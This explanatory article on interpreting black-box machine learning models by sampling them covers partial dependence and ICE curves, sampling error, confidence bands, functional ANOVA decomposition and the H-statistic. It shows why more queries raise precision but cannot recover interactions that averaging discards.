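# Sampling a black-box model: why more samples make an explanation more precise but not complete

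## What does it mean to explain a model by sampling it?

A machine learning model is a function fitted to data. It takes in values called features (e.g. a patient's age, weight and blood sugar) and returns an output, such as a risk score. Some models are simple enough to read. In a linear regression, each feature has one coefficient, which gives the change in the output when that feature goes up by one unit. A neural network is also just arithmetic, but a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and nobody can follow them all.

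Interpretable machine learning tries to make such models understandable. Some of its methods study the model's internal parts. Others treat the model as a black box, which means the analyst studies it only through its inputs and outputs. In each query, the analyst chooses an input, runs the model and records the output. After enough queries, the analyst summarizes the outputs as a curve, a few numbers or a small model that imitates the original, and that summary is the explanation.

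The procedure works on any model because it doesn't use the model's internals, so it is called model-agnostic. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (2016) argues for separating the explanation from the model in this way. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on the subject, the main benefit is flexibility, because an analyst can replace the model with a better one and keep drawing the same kind of plot. The idea is older than the field. *Bridging Gaps in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Scholbeck, 2024) connects it to sensitivity analysis, which took its modern form in the 1970s and 1980s. Earth scientists and engineers use sensitivity analysis to find out which inputs most affect a complicated simulation.

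Querying a model is often easy, so the obvious way to improve an inadequate explanation is to run more queries. Whether this works depends on how the explanation method uses the outputs.

### Four steps

*Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation* (Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues, 2019) identifies four steps shared by a collection of explanation methods that had looked unrelated. The analyst first samples some rows of data, mainly to reduce computation, and then intervenes by overwriting some of the values in those rows. Next, the analyst queries the model for a prediction on every altered row. Finally, the analyst aggregates the outputs, usually by averaging them. Scholbeck and colleagues also count fitting a simple model to the outputs as aggregation, because it condenses many data points into one function.

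Permutation feature importance, a common way to rank features, shows how little the recipe requires. The intervention shuffles one column of the data, such as age, so that each patient gets some other patient's age. The aggregation subtracts the model's error on the original data from its error on the shuffled data. If the error hardly grows, the model was not relying much on age.

Each query returns the model's own output for that row, so the prediction step loses nothing. An explanation can still fall short of the model because nobody queried certain inputs, or because the aggregation reduced many outputs to a few numbers. More queries cover more of the inputs but do not change the aggregation.

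### Partial dependence by hand

Partial dependence, which the statistician Jerome Friedman described in 2001, runs through all four steps in a few lines of arithmetic. Pick a feature and a value *v*. Set the feature to *v* in every row, leave the other features as they are, run the model on each row, and average the outputs:

$$\widehat{PD}_j(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\left(v,\; x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}\right)$$

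Here *f* is the model, *j* the chosen feature, *n* the number of rows, and $x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}$ stands for the values of all the other features in row *i*. The rows over which an explanation averages are its background data. The hat marks an estimate, because the rows are only a sample. What the formula estimates is the average over the whole population from which the rows came:

$$PD_j(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[f\left(v,\; X_{\setminus j}\right)\right]$$

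To draw a curve, the analyst repeats the calculation at a series of values, which *Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, 2022) calls grid points.

In this invented example, a black box scores a patient's risk of diabetes from 0 to 100 using age, body mass index (BMI) and blood glucose. The background data consist of four patients. The analyst wants the partial dependence of the score on glucose at 90, 110 and 130 milligrams per decilitre.

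| Patient | Age | BMI | Measured glucose | Output, glucose set to 90 | Output, glucose set to 110 | Output, glucose set to 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 22 | 88 | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 50 | 31 | 110 | 15 | 25 | 55 |
| C | 62 | 27 | 104 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| D | 71 | 24 | 95 | 12 | 19 | 41 |

The three points are the column averages:

- at 90: (5 + 15 + 20 + 12) / 4 = 13
- at 110: (10 + 25 + 30 + 19) / 4 = 21
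- at 130: (30 + 55 + 50 + 41) / 4 = 44

That took 3 × 4 = 12 queries. The measured glucose values play no part in the result, since the intervention overwrites them.

The table also contains four individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, each showing the model's outputs for a single data row before any averaging. Patient A's curve, read from left to right, is 5, 10 and 30. Partial dependence is the average of the ICE curves.

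Overwriting values can create unlikely inputs. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. Setting everyone's height to two metres creates two-metre people who weigh less than 50 kilograms, and the model's outputs for these people count as much in the average as any others.

An instance explanation explains one prediction, such as the score of 25 that the black box gives patient B at the measured glucose of 110. It often consists of attributions, one number per feature for that feature's share in the prediction. The popular methods SHAP and LIME both produce attributions. LIME gets them from a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box over some range of inputs.

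### The glucose valley of 2016

*Using Visual Analytics to Interpret Predictive Machine Learning Models* (Krause, Perer and Bertini, 2016), a short workshop paper, made an early argument for explaining models from the outside, which included a real glucose curve. It questioned the view, which many researchers then took for granted, that there is a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. That view goes back to a 2001 essay by the statistician Leo Breiman.

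An analyst can observe a model's behaviour in three ways. The first is to feed in whole items, such as one patient's record, and look at the output. The second is to follow one feature and see how the output changes with its value. The third is to try to display many features at once and how they relate to the outcome. The inputs may come from the training data or from held-out test data, or the analyst may make them up. Krause, Perer and Ng (2016) built Prospector, in which the user drags sliders to make up a patient and watches the predicted risk change. In *Interacting with Predictions*, they describe trying it with a team of data scientists who were improving models that detect the onset of diabetes from medical records.

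The glucose curve came from Prospector and followed a single feature. This partial dependence curve dipped in the middle, showing a low risk at the average glucose value, although one would expect the risk score to rise with glucose. A histogram under the plot showed that most patients had exactly that average value. Many of them had no glucose result on file, and the data preparation had imputed the average in its place. An average reading therefore mostly meant a missing reading, and it carried little information about the patient's blood sugar. The curve exposed a fault that an accuracy score would not have, but explaining it took the histogram and some knowledge of how the data came about.

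Krause and colleagues concluded from cases like this that the conflict between accuracy and interpretability "may actually be a false dichotomy". If people can interpret a model by its input-output behaviour, whatever its internal structure, they can pick the most accurate model and explain it from outside. But Krause and colleagues called their two software systems "initial anecdotal evidence" and asked for user studies.

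The argument depends on its "if". Catching a data fault is a good reason to draw such curves, but a much weaker reason to think that someone who has seen them understands the model. This sort of fault can also be caught without a black box. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, found a fault similar to the glucose valley in data on deaths from pneumonia. The data recorded no heart rate for 91% of patients and coded the gap as zero. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, so the model had no data in the normal range and assigned it a raised risk. Chen and colleagues saw this without any queries because their model is readable by design. It adds up one curve per feature and, at most, a few for pairs of features. They regard such models as highly accurate too, so their approach is another way to deny that accuracy and interpretability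 conflict, but it relies on making the model itself readable, which Krause and colleagues had hoped to make unnecessary.

### Three meanings of "granular"

People who find an explanation too crude tend to ask for a more granular one. "Granular" can refer to sampling density, resolution or scope, and the table of four patients is enough to show how these differ.

Sampling density is the number of queries used to produce an explanation. If we replace the four patients with 400 from the same population, the glucose curve takes 1,200 queries instead of 12. Its averages are steadier, but it still has three points and describes the same population.

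Resolution is the number of separate parts in the explanation. The parts of a curve are its points, so going from 90 to 130 in steps of one gives 41 parts instead of three. The parts of an instance explanation may be features or regions of an image. For a fixed number of queries, increasing the resolution reduces the density. With 1,200 queries, a curve of three points can use 400 patients at each point, while a curve of 41 points can use about 29.

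An explanation's scope is the set of inputs for which it should hold. Patient A's ICE curve describes only patient A. Averaging the curves for C and D gives 16, 24.5 and 45.5, a curve for patients over 60. The average of all four rows represents all patients. Scholbeck calls these levels local, regional and global. Narrowing the scope from all patients to those over 60 reduces the number of queries from 12 to six, but it can make the explanation more detailed in one sense.

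### Precise, faithful, understandable

What an analyst gains from finer granularity also needs sorting out, because a good explanation has several virtues and they do not arrive together.

Precision is how little an explanation would change if someone repeated the sampling. Fidelity is how closely the explanation reproduces the model's outputs over a stated scope. Consider a train that runs on time from Monday to Friday and 14 minutes late on Saturdays and Sundays. Someone who logs it every day for ten years will report an average delay of four minutes, and another ten years of logging would give the same figure. The figure is very precise but has poor fidelity, since the train is never four minutes late. More logging cannot fix this, but giving separate figures for weekdays and weekends fixes it completely. An explanation's misfit is the error that remains, however many queries the analyst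 makes, because the explanation's form is too simple. An explanation has complete faithfulness if it has no error over its scope.

*Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, also by Molnar, defines fidelity in much the same way but has no separate word for precision. The nearest term is stability, meaning that similar instances get similar explanations. An explanation can lack stability because its sampling is random or because the method reacts strongly to small differences between instances, whereas precision concerns only the sampling.

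Interpretability is how well a person can understand an explanation and use it to predict the model's output. A full fare table for a railway with 300 stations lists the correct price for all 44,850 pairs of stations. Its fidelity is complete, but a traveller who has leafed through it will have little idea what an unfamiliar journey costs without looking it up. The rule "about 20 cents a kilometre" gets many prices slightly wrong but is far easier to use. Supposedly readable models can also be too large to understand. Krause and colleagues point out that classification rules are considered interpretable, but ask how anyone could interpret hundreds or thousands of them.

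Interpretability is the hardest of the three to define. Molnar considers two definitions from the literature. The first is the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, but this leaves "understand" undefined. The second is the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. This is measurable but narrow, because a ranking of features by importance can be informative without letting anyone predict a single output. Prediction is still the better test for the question of sampling, because both a person's understanding of the model and an explanation's fidelity can then be measured by how far a guess is from the model's output.

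### A model with a known formula

Fidelity is awkward to study on real models, since there is no correct explanation against which to check the one on offer. A model with a known formula removes the difficulty. The following one has three features:

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = x_1 + 3\,x_2\,x_3$$

Each of the three features is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, meaning every value in that range is equally likely. The features are independent, so knowing one gives no information about the others. The product of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is an interaction, an effect of several features together that is not the sum of their separate effects. It has order two because it involves two features.

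An analyst who treats this model as a black box can query it but can't see its formula. For example, setting $x_1$ to 0.5, $x_2$ to −1 and $x_3$ to 0.5 returns −1, which the model computes as 0.5 + 3 × (−1) × 0.5.

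## What improves when a partial dependence curve uses more samples?

A partial dependence curve has two sample sizes, the number of points along the curve (*G*) and the number of background rows (*N*). Computing the curve takes *G* × *N* queries.

Using too few rows puts the points at the wrong height. The line joining the points also misses what the true curve does between them if there are too few points.

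### The error from background rows

Take a single point on the curve, where the chosen feature has the value *v*. The model's outputs there differ from row to row because the other features differ. Call the variance of these outputs σ²(*v*). If the analyst draws the rows independently, the variance of their sum is *N*σ²(*v*), and dividing the sum by *N* divides the variance by *N*²:

$$\mathrm{Var}\left[\widehat{PD}_j(v)\right] = \frac{N\sigma^2(v)}{N^2} = \frac{\sigma^2(v)}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma(v)}{\sqrt{N}}$$

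The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true average. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) cites a rule of thumb that 100 rows give a relative error of 10% and 10,000 rows give 1%.

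In the example model, *f* = x₁ + 3x₂x₃, setting x₂ to 1 leaves x₁ + 3x₃. A feature spread evenly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3, so the outputs have a variance of 1/3 + 9 × 1/3 = 10/3 and a standard deviation of about 1.83. The curve's standard error at x₂ = 1 is about 0.18 with 100 rows and 0.018 with 10,000.

The number of rows a real model needs has to be found by experiment. In *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024) trained models on 96 benchmark datasets and used partial dependence to measure the importance of the leading effects. They then repeated the measurement with small random samples of background rows. They found discrepancies of more than 30% in 18 datasets with 50 rows, and in nine with 100 rows. They suggest computing the curves with 100 rows and then 200 to check whether the results agree.

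### A slope that isn't there

The true partial dependence curve for x₂ in the example model is flat. At any value *v*, the model returns x₁ + 3*v*x₃, and since x₁ and x₃ both average zero over the population, so does the output. With a finite sample, the analyst gets this instead:

$$\widehat{PD}_2(v) = \bar{x}_1 + 3\,\bar{x}_3\,v$$

The estimated partial dependence curve for x₂ is a straight line with slope 3x̄₃, where x̄₃ is the average of x₃ over the background rows. The line is level only if that average is exactly zero. With 100 rows, the average typically differs from zero by about 0.06, which gives an upward or downward slope of about 0.17. The analyst sees an output that rises or falls steadily with x₂, when on average it does neither.

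Adding grid points does not make the curve more accurate. Every point uses the same rows and hence the same x̄₃, so all the points lie on the same wrong line.

| Grid points | Background rows | Queries | Standard error at x₂ = 1 | Typical false slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.058 | 0.055 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

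The 50-point curve may look more trustworthy because people tend to read smooth lines as precise. If the analyst drew new rows for every point, the points would scatter around zero and the noise would be easy to see.

The estimated curve for x₁, by contrast, is *v* plus three times the sample average of x₂x₃. That average doesn't depend on *v*, so sampling error can shift the whole line up or down, but its slope is exactly 1 even with a single background row. Often only the shape of a curve matters, so analysts centre it to remove such vertical shifts. Dassen, Hou and Kronseder, in *Introduction to Partial Dependence Plots (PDP) and Individual Conditional Expectation (ICE)*, centre ICE curves by subtracting each curve's value at a chosen anchor, such as the lowest observed value of the feature. After centring, the ICE curves for x₁ all coincide, while those for x₂ fan out with slopes of 3x₃.

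Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, prove in general that the sampling variance of a mean-centred curve comes entirely from interactions involving the chosen feature, so it is zero when there are none. They also ran simulations on a standard test function, with sample sizes from ten to a million and 50 repetitions at each size. The squared error fell roughly as 1/*N* for a feature involved in an interaction, and was negligible at every size for a feature with a purely additive effect.

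The false slope also occurs in practice. Liu and colleagues trained a tree-based model on data from the function x₁ + 2x₁x₂, which has the same kind of interaction as the example model. When they estimated the effect of x₁ with 100 background rows, the slope was slightly off.

### Between the grid points

Plotting software usually joins the grid points with straight lines. If the true curve bends gently, the interpolation error shrinks quickly as *G* grows. If the points are *h* apart, the error is at most *Mh*²/8, where *M* is the largest second derivative of the curve (a measure of how sharply it bends). Doubling the number of intervals therefore cuts this bound to a quarter. The example model's curves are all straight, so two points are enough for each.

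The bound is useless if the curve can jump, and an analyst who only queries a model can't rule that out. *WOODELF++* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) gives the example of a model of television ratings with a sharp lunchtime spike from 11:30 to 13:00. A grid at 6:00, 10:00, 14:00 and 18:00 misses the spike. Averaging over a million background rows would estimate the heights of those four points almost perfectly, but the plot would still show no spike. Nine points, one every 90 minutes, would be sure to hit it at least once, but the plot would show a triangle of the wrong width.

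A spike can also be a single value wide. In another of their examples, a fraud model rates users as riskier if they leave their annual salary at the default of 60,000. Even 1,000 evenly spaced points might miss that value. Placing grid points at quantiles, so that equal shares of the data lie between them, would help here, but only because many rows share the value. If a tenth of users kept the default, a grid with a point at every twentieth of the data would land on it.

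For models built from decision trees, the right grid can close the gap completely. The output of such a model changes only when a feature crosses one of the model's fixed thresholds, so Wettenstein and colleagues use those thresholds as the grid. For the transaction amount in a fraud-detection model, 66 such points reproduced every step of the curve, while 100 evenly spaced points did not. This guarantee is not available for a black box, because the analyst has to read the thresholds out of the model.

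### Confidence bands

The spread of the outputs at a grid point also shows how precise their average is. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, estimate the variance of the average from the same queries that produced it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(v) = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f\left(v, x^{(i)}_{\setminus j}\right) - \widehat{PD}_j(v)\right)^2$$

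A 95% confidence band extends *t* times the square root of this variance above and below the curve. The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.98 for 100 rows. If the analyst repeated the sampling many times, about 95% of the bands would contain the model's true average at that point. With four rows, *t* is 3.18, and the band around the diabetes score of 44 at a glucose of 130 runs from 26.5 to 61.5.

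For x₂ in the example model, the band from 100 rows extends about 0.11 above and below the curve at x₂ = 0, widening to about 0.36 at each end. Both a flat line and a line with a false slope of 0.17 fit inside it, so an analyst who draws the band can see that the slope may be an accident of sampling.

These bands are pointwise, so the chance that the true curve leaves them somewhere can be higher than 5%. They also measure only the error from sampling background rows, so a spike between grid points can lie far outside them.

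### The model's curve and the world's

The band described so far applies to a single, fixed model. That is enough for a bank that wants to know how its own credit model responds to income. But a medical researcher who wants to know how heart disease varies with age faces another source of uncertainty, because a different sample of patients would have produced a different model and curve.

Molnar and colleagues separate the two cases. Their "model-PD" is the curve of one trained model. Their "learner-PD" is the average curve over the models that the same learning procedure would produce from different training samples. To estimate the learner-PD, they train the model about 15 times on resampled data, compute a curve each time from the rows left out of training, and calculate the band from the spread of the curves.

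The resampled training sets overlap, so the refitted models are too similar and the confidence band is too narrow. In simulations with 10,000 repetitions, bands meant to contain the learner's average curve 95% of the time did so only 33% to 59% of the time. A correction for the overlap raised this to between 80% and 98%. Even a band that contains the average curve at the intended rate can miss the true relationship, since a learning procedure that always fits straight lines will get a curved relationship wrong on every refit.

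Molnar and colleagues also tried the method on 918 heart patients, using a variant of partial dependence that fills in the other features with values plausible for each age. The curve from a single random forest (an average of many decision trees) had a bump around age 50. Averaging over refits smoothed the bump and gave a wider band. They warn that a narrow band around one model's curve can give "a false sense of confidence".

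Most of the uncertainty in a partial dependence curve may come from differences between trained models, which more queries can't reduce. Heiß and colleagues measured both sources of uncertainty for a well-tuned tree-based model trained on 1,250 rows. For a feature with interactions, differences between trained models accounted for 0.0209 of the curve's total variance of 0.0217, so unlimited background rows would have removed less than 4% of it. They also compared background rows from the training data with rows held back from training. Held-out rows are cleaner in theory, but the bias from using training rows was negligible in their simulations, and the larger number of rows usually made up for it.

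Missing data add another source of error. If an analyst fills each gap with a single guess, as happened with the hospital data behind the glucose valley, the guesses are treated as measurements in all later calculations. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, deleted up to 40% of the values in simulated datasets and found that filling the gaps once made the confidence bands too narrow. Filling them many times with different plausible values, and including the variation between versions in the band, brought coverage close to 95% in most cases.

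### The same precision from fewer queries

Choosing rows deliberately can be more efficient than sampling them at random. In the example model, if the analyst pairs every background row with its mirror image, reversing the signs of x₁ and x₃, the sampled values of x₃ average exactly zero and the false slope disappears, even with only two rows. The analyst needs some knowledge of the data to do this, but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

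Baniecki and colleagues do something similar for real data, which lacks such symmetry. They use kernel thinning, an algorithm that picks a small set of rows whose distribution stays close to that of the full dataset. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. They tested feature-effect curves, including partial dependence, on 30 datasets, and the chosen rows gave a smaller error than the same number of random rows on every dataset. They also report that, across several explanation methods, thinning often matched the error of random sampling with a half to a third of the queries. They measured error against the explanation from the full validation data, so thinning reproduces that explanation with fewer queries but doesn't remove any error in the validation sample itself.

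Computation can be reduced much further for tree-based models. Each tree sorts inputs into boxes, called leaves, and returns one number per leaf. Liu and colleagues' algorithm, FastPD, first counts how many background rows would reach each leaf if the tree ignored its tests on the chosen feature. It then reuses these counts for every point on the curve, so running time grows with *G* + *N* instead of *G* × *N*. With 8,000 background rows and 8,000 evaluation points, FastPD took 1.26 seconds to compute partial dependence for every combination of seven features, while direct querying took almost four hours.

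WOODELF++, the 2026 algorithm by Wettenstein and colleagues, is faster still. On a fraud dataset with 472,432 rows and 397 features, the widely used software library scikit-learn needed 58.5 minutes to compute five-point curves for all features, while FastPD needed 99 seconds and WOODELF++ needed 14.5. With 100 points per curve, scikit-learn would need an estimated 19 hours, while WOODELF++ took 14.8 seconds. Adding points to a curve now takes almost no extra time for tree-based models, but only because both algorithms read the trees. To use FastPD on a black box, the analyst would first have to fit a tree-based surrogate to its outputs, and the surrogate's errors would carry over to the curve.

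Faster methods can also be less accurate. A shortcut for trees that Friedman proposed in 2001 replaces the background rows with counts of how many training rows passed through each branch. Liu and colleagues show that when features are correlated, its result is not guaranteed to approach the true curve, however much data the analyst has. It produced discrepancies of more than 30% on 33 of their 96 datasets, and a random sample of just 50 rows did better.

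### Where the estimate converges

Plain averaging over background rows does not have this defect. Liu and colleagues prove that if the model's outputs are bounded and the rows are drawn independently, the estimate at each point converges to the partial dependence as *N* grows. Adding grid points fills in the rest of the curve, except for any spikes that still fall between them.

As the sample grows, the partial dependence curve for x₂ in the example model converges to a flat line at zero. But the outputs averaged at x₂ = 1 range from −4 to 4, with a standard deviation of 1.83, and adding rows does not change this spread. The curve shows the model's average output, which can be flat even where x₂ has a large effect on individual rows.

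## What does a partial dependence curve leave out at any sample size?

Even a partial dependence curve with no sampling error differs from the model, because it averages over every feature it doesn't show. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition identifies exactly what that averaging discards.

### Splitting a model into effects

The decomposition, which Hoeffding introduced in 1948, writes a model with *d* features as a sum of simpler functions:

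$$f(x) = f_\emptyset + \sum_{j} f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots + f_{1 \dots d}(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

The first term is a constant, the model's average output. Each $f_j$ is the main effect of one feature, and each $f_{jk}$ is what a pair of features adds beyond their two main effects. The sum continues through triples and larger groups to one term for all the features together. The terms for two or more features are called interactions.

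Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, set out the rule for calculating these terms when the features are independent. To find the effect of a set *S* of features, hold those features fixed, average the output over all the others, and subtract the effects of every smaller set inside *S*:

$$f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\setminus S})\right] - \sum_{T \subsetneq S} f_T(x_T)$$

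For the example model, *f* = x₁ + 3x₂x₃, the rule gives:

| Features held fixed | Average output | Smaller effects to subtract | Effect | Variance of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | x₁ | 0 | x₁ | 1/3 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | x₁ | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 3x₂x₃ | 0 | 3x₂x₃ | 1 |
| all three | x₁ + 3x₂x₃ | x₁ + 3x₂x₃ | 0 | 0 |

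A feature's partial dependence is the model's average output when only that feature is held fixed. The partial dependence curve is therefore the constant plus that feature's main effect, $PD_j(v) = f_\emptyset + f_j(v)$, and includes no interaction terms.

To see where the interactions go, take the pair effect of x₂ and x₃. By the rule, it is the average output with both features fixed, minus $f_2$, $f_3$ and $f_\emptyset$. Now average it over x₃ while x₂ stays fixed. The first part turns into the partial dependence of x₂, which is $f_\emptyset + f_2$, and $f_3$ averages to zero. What remains is

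$$f_\emptyset + f_2(x_2) - f_2(x_2) - 0 - f_\emptyset = 0$$

Interactions of every order cancel in the same way. In the example, at x₂ = 1, the output rises by 1.5 for a row with x₃ = 0.5 and falls by 1.5 for a row with x₃ = −0.5, so the average doesn't change.

Because the features are independent, the variances of the effects add up to the variance of the output, 1/3 + 1 = 4/3. The three partial dependence curves contain only the main effects, which account for 25% of the output's variance even if the curves are exact and come from infinitely many samples. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1, the model returns 3. If x₃ changes to −1, it returns −3. The three curves add up to 0 in both cases.

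No other set of one-feature curves can reduce the misfit below a mean squared error of 1. The term 3x₂x₃ averages to zero at any fixed value of x₁, x₂ or x₃, so it is uncorrelated with any function of one feature.

Herbinger and colleagues use a similar model, with the term 3x₁x₂, to show why explanation methods give conflicting results. A method that averages over x₂ gives x₁ an effect of zero, while a method that counts interactions in full gives it an effect of 3x₁x₂. Both calculations are correct, but an analyst who sees only the first result will conclude that the model ignores x₁.

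### What ICE curves and surfaces recover

Without the averaging, the interaction becomes visible because the ICE curves for x₂ fan out. Dassen and colleagues describe a variant that plots the slope of each ICE curve instead of its height. If a feature has no interactions, the model is a function of that feature plus a function of the others, so the slope at any given value is the same for all rows and the plot shows a single line. For x₂ in the example model, the plot shows horizontal lines at heights between −3 and 3. Any such spread means that x₂ interacts with at least one other feature.

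The spread of the ICE curves doesn't show which feature x₂ interacts with. The model x₃ + 3x₁x₂ has the same distribution of ICE curves for x₂ as the example model, but in it x₂ interacts with x₁ instead of x₃. An analyst could look for the interacting feature by colouring each line by its row's value of another feature. In the example model, colouring by x₃, but not by x₁, would sort the lines from falling to rising. With 20 features there are 19 colourings to try, and if a feature interacts with several others, no single colouring will sort the lines completely.

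A two-feature surface applies partial dependence to a pair. The analyst sets x₂ and x₃ to chosen values in every row and averages over x₁ alone:

$$PD_{23}(v, w) = \mathbb{E}[X_1] + 3vw = 3vw$$

The surface for x₂ and x₃ is high in two opposite corners and low in the other two. Together with the curve for x₁, it reproduces the example model exactly. The estimate from a finite sample is x̄₁ + 3*vw*, so even one background row gives exactly the right shape. But the analyst has to choose the right pair. The surface for x₁ and x₂ is a plane that slopes with x₁ and is flat along x₂, so it adds nothing to the two separate curves.

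Surfaces are also harder to read than curves. In Dassen and colleagues' plots of a model of survival on the *Titanic*, the combined effect of age and sex is clear because each sex has its own curve, but for age and fare the reader has to judge shades of colour. Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, make the same complaint about two-feature plots and propose sorting interactions by their form, so that the simpler ones need only a curve. The product 3x₂x₃ belongs to the simplest kind, because the slope of the output with respect to x₂ depends on x₃ alone, so a single line plotting 3x₃ against x₃ shows the whole interaction. Their method is designed for pairs of features, and in their tests it had trouble with strongly correlated features and higher-order interactions.

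They also give an example where the average curve is misleading but not flat. An invented model predicts power consumption from the hour of the day, the temperature and whether it is a weekend. Predicted consumption follows a daily wave on weekdays but not at weekends. If half the rows are weekend rows, the partial dependence curve for the hour shows the wave at half its height, which is wrong for every day of the week. ICE curves would separate into two groups, and one curve for weekdays and another for weekends would describe the pattern well. An interaction with temperature, which varies continuously, doesn't separate the curves into such clear groups.

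### Counting the displays

A partial dependence surface shows the joint effect of only two features. The model *f* = x₁x₂x₃, with the same independent features, has three flat curves and three flat surfaces, because the product averages to zero over any one feature. Even with perfect precision, these six plots would give an analyst no sign that the output ever changes.

A model with *d* features has *d*!/(*k*!(*d* − *k*)!) possible effects that involve exactly *k* of them. With 20 features, there are 20 main effects, 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 quadruples. The total for all values of *k* from 1 to 20 is 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575, and more than a million of these effects involve at least five features. Most of them may be zero or negligible in a given model, but an analyst who can only query the model doesn't know in advance which ones.

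Even plotting only pairs of features can produce many surfaces to inspect. In *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2022) arrange all the curves and surfaces in a square matrix, with the curves on the diagonal. For 20 features, the matrix would hold 190 different surfaces. For a model of cervical cancer risk with 14 features, and therefore 91 pairs, they used a numerical measure of interaction to choose eight pairs to plot. If the measure is poor, this selection may leave out important interactions.

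### Measuring how much the plots explain

Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, proposed a number for how closely a partial dependence plot matches the model it came from. For each row of data, compare the model's output with the height of the plot at that row's feature values. Average the squared differences, and divide by the same average for a plot that is level at the mean output:

$$\Upsilon(PD_S) = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\left(f(x^{(i)}) - PD_S(x^{(i)}_S)\right)^2}{\sum_{i}\left(f(x^{(i)}) - PD_\emptyset\right)^2}$$

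Here $PD_\emptyset$ is the mean output, and *S* may contain one or more features. A value of 1 means the plot reproduces every output, and 0 means it does no better than the mean. In the example model, the curve for x₁ scores 0.25, the curves for x₂ and x₃ each score 0, and the surface for x₂ and x₃ scores 0.75. The measure is a form of fidelity evaluated over the data.

Szepannek trained a random forest on the Boston housing data to predict house prices. The best single partial dependence curve, for the share of lower-status residents, scored 0.512, while a surface for that share and the number of rooms scored 0.759.

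The plots did much worse in credit scoring, where regulators require banks to understand their models. Szepannek and Lübke (2023), in *How much do we see?*, trained a random forest on 1,000 German loans with 20 features. The partial dependence curve for loan length looks sensible, with the risk of default rising until about 45 months and then levelling off, but it scored only 0.077. The best curve, for the status of the borrower's account, scored 0.221, and the best surface scored 0.304. Reaching 0.8 took the joint partial dependence of nine features, which is too many to plot.

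A low score for one plot doesn't prove that the model contains interactions. If a model added up 20 independent features of equal weight, each curve would score 0.05, but the 20 curves together would reproduce the model exactly. With independent features, the scores of the single curves add up to the share of variance that all the main effects explain. For the credit model, they add up to 0.61. The nine features whose joint partial dependence scored 0.805 have single scores that add up to 0.57, so interactions among those nine would account for the other 0.24 of the joint score.

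These sums are rough because the features in credit data are not independent. In the Boston data, for example, the scores of the two best curves add up to 0.922, but the surface for the same two features scored only 0.759. The reliable method is to add up the curves themselves, row by row, and compare the total with the model's output. Szepannek left open how high a score should be for an explanation to count as sufficient.

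### The H-statistic

To decide which surfaces are worth drawing, analysts often use the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu (2008) proposed in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. If two features don't interact, their surface is just the sum of their two curves. The statistic measures how far this fails. With every partial dependence function shifted to have a mean of zero, it is

$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_{i}\left[PD_{jk}(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)}) - PD_j(x_j^{(i)}) - PD_k(x_k^{(i)})\right]^2}{\sum_{i} PD_{jk}^2(x_j^{(i)}, x_k^{(i)})}$$

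In the example model, the pair x₂ and x₃ has an H² of 1, because their individual curves capture none of the variation in their joint surface, and the other two pairs have an H² of 0.

A second version tests one feature against all the others. It subtracts that feature's curve and the joint partial dependence of the other features from the model's output, then divides the variance of the remainder by the variance of the output. This gives 0.75 for x₂ and for x₃, and 0 for x₁. A third version tests triples. An analyst can therefore test single features first, then pairs among the features that interact, and then triples only where a feature interacts with at least two others.

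Friedman and Popescu tried this search on artificial data with 100 features, of which 92 were pure noise. The true function contained one interaction among three features and one between two others, and the search found both and no others. The search can therefore recover a model's structure without checking a million possible effects. They warn, however, that they chose a function with sharp distinctions, but in practice features often interact in many ways and to varying degrees.

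H measures how much of a pair's joint effect is interaction, but not how much that interaction contributes to the model's output. If the example model were x₁ + 0.01x₂x₃, x₂ and x₃ would still have an H² of 1, although their interaction would account for only about 0.003% of the output's variance. Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole output instead when only influential interactions are of interest. H also doesn't show the form of an interaction, so the analyst needs the surface to see whether the two features reinforce or offset each other.

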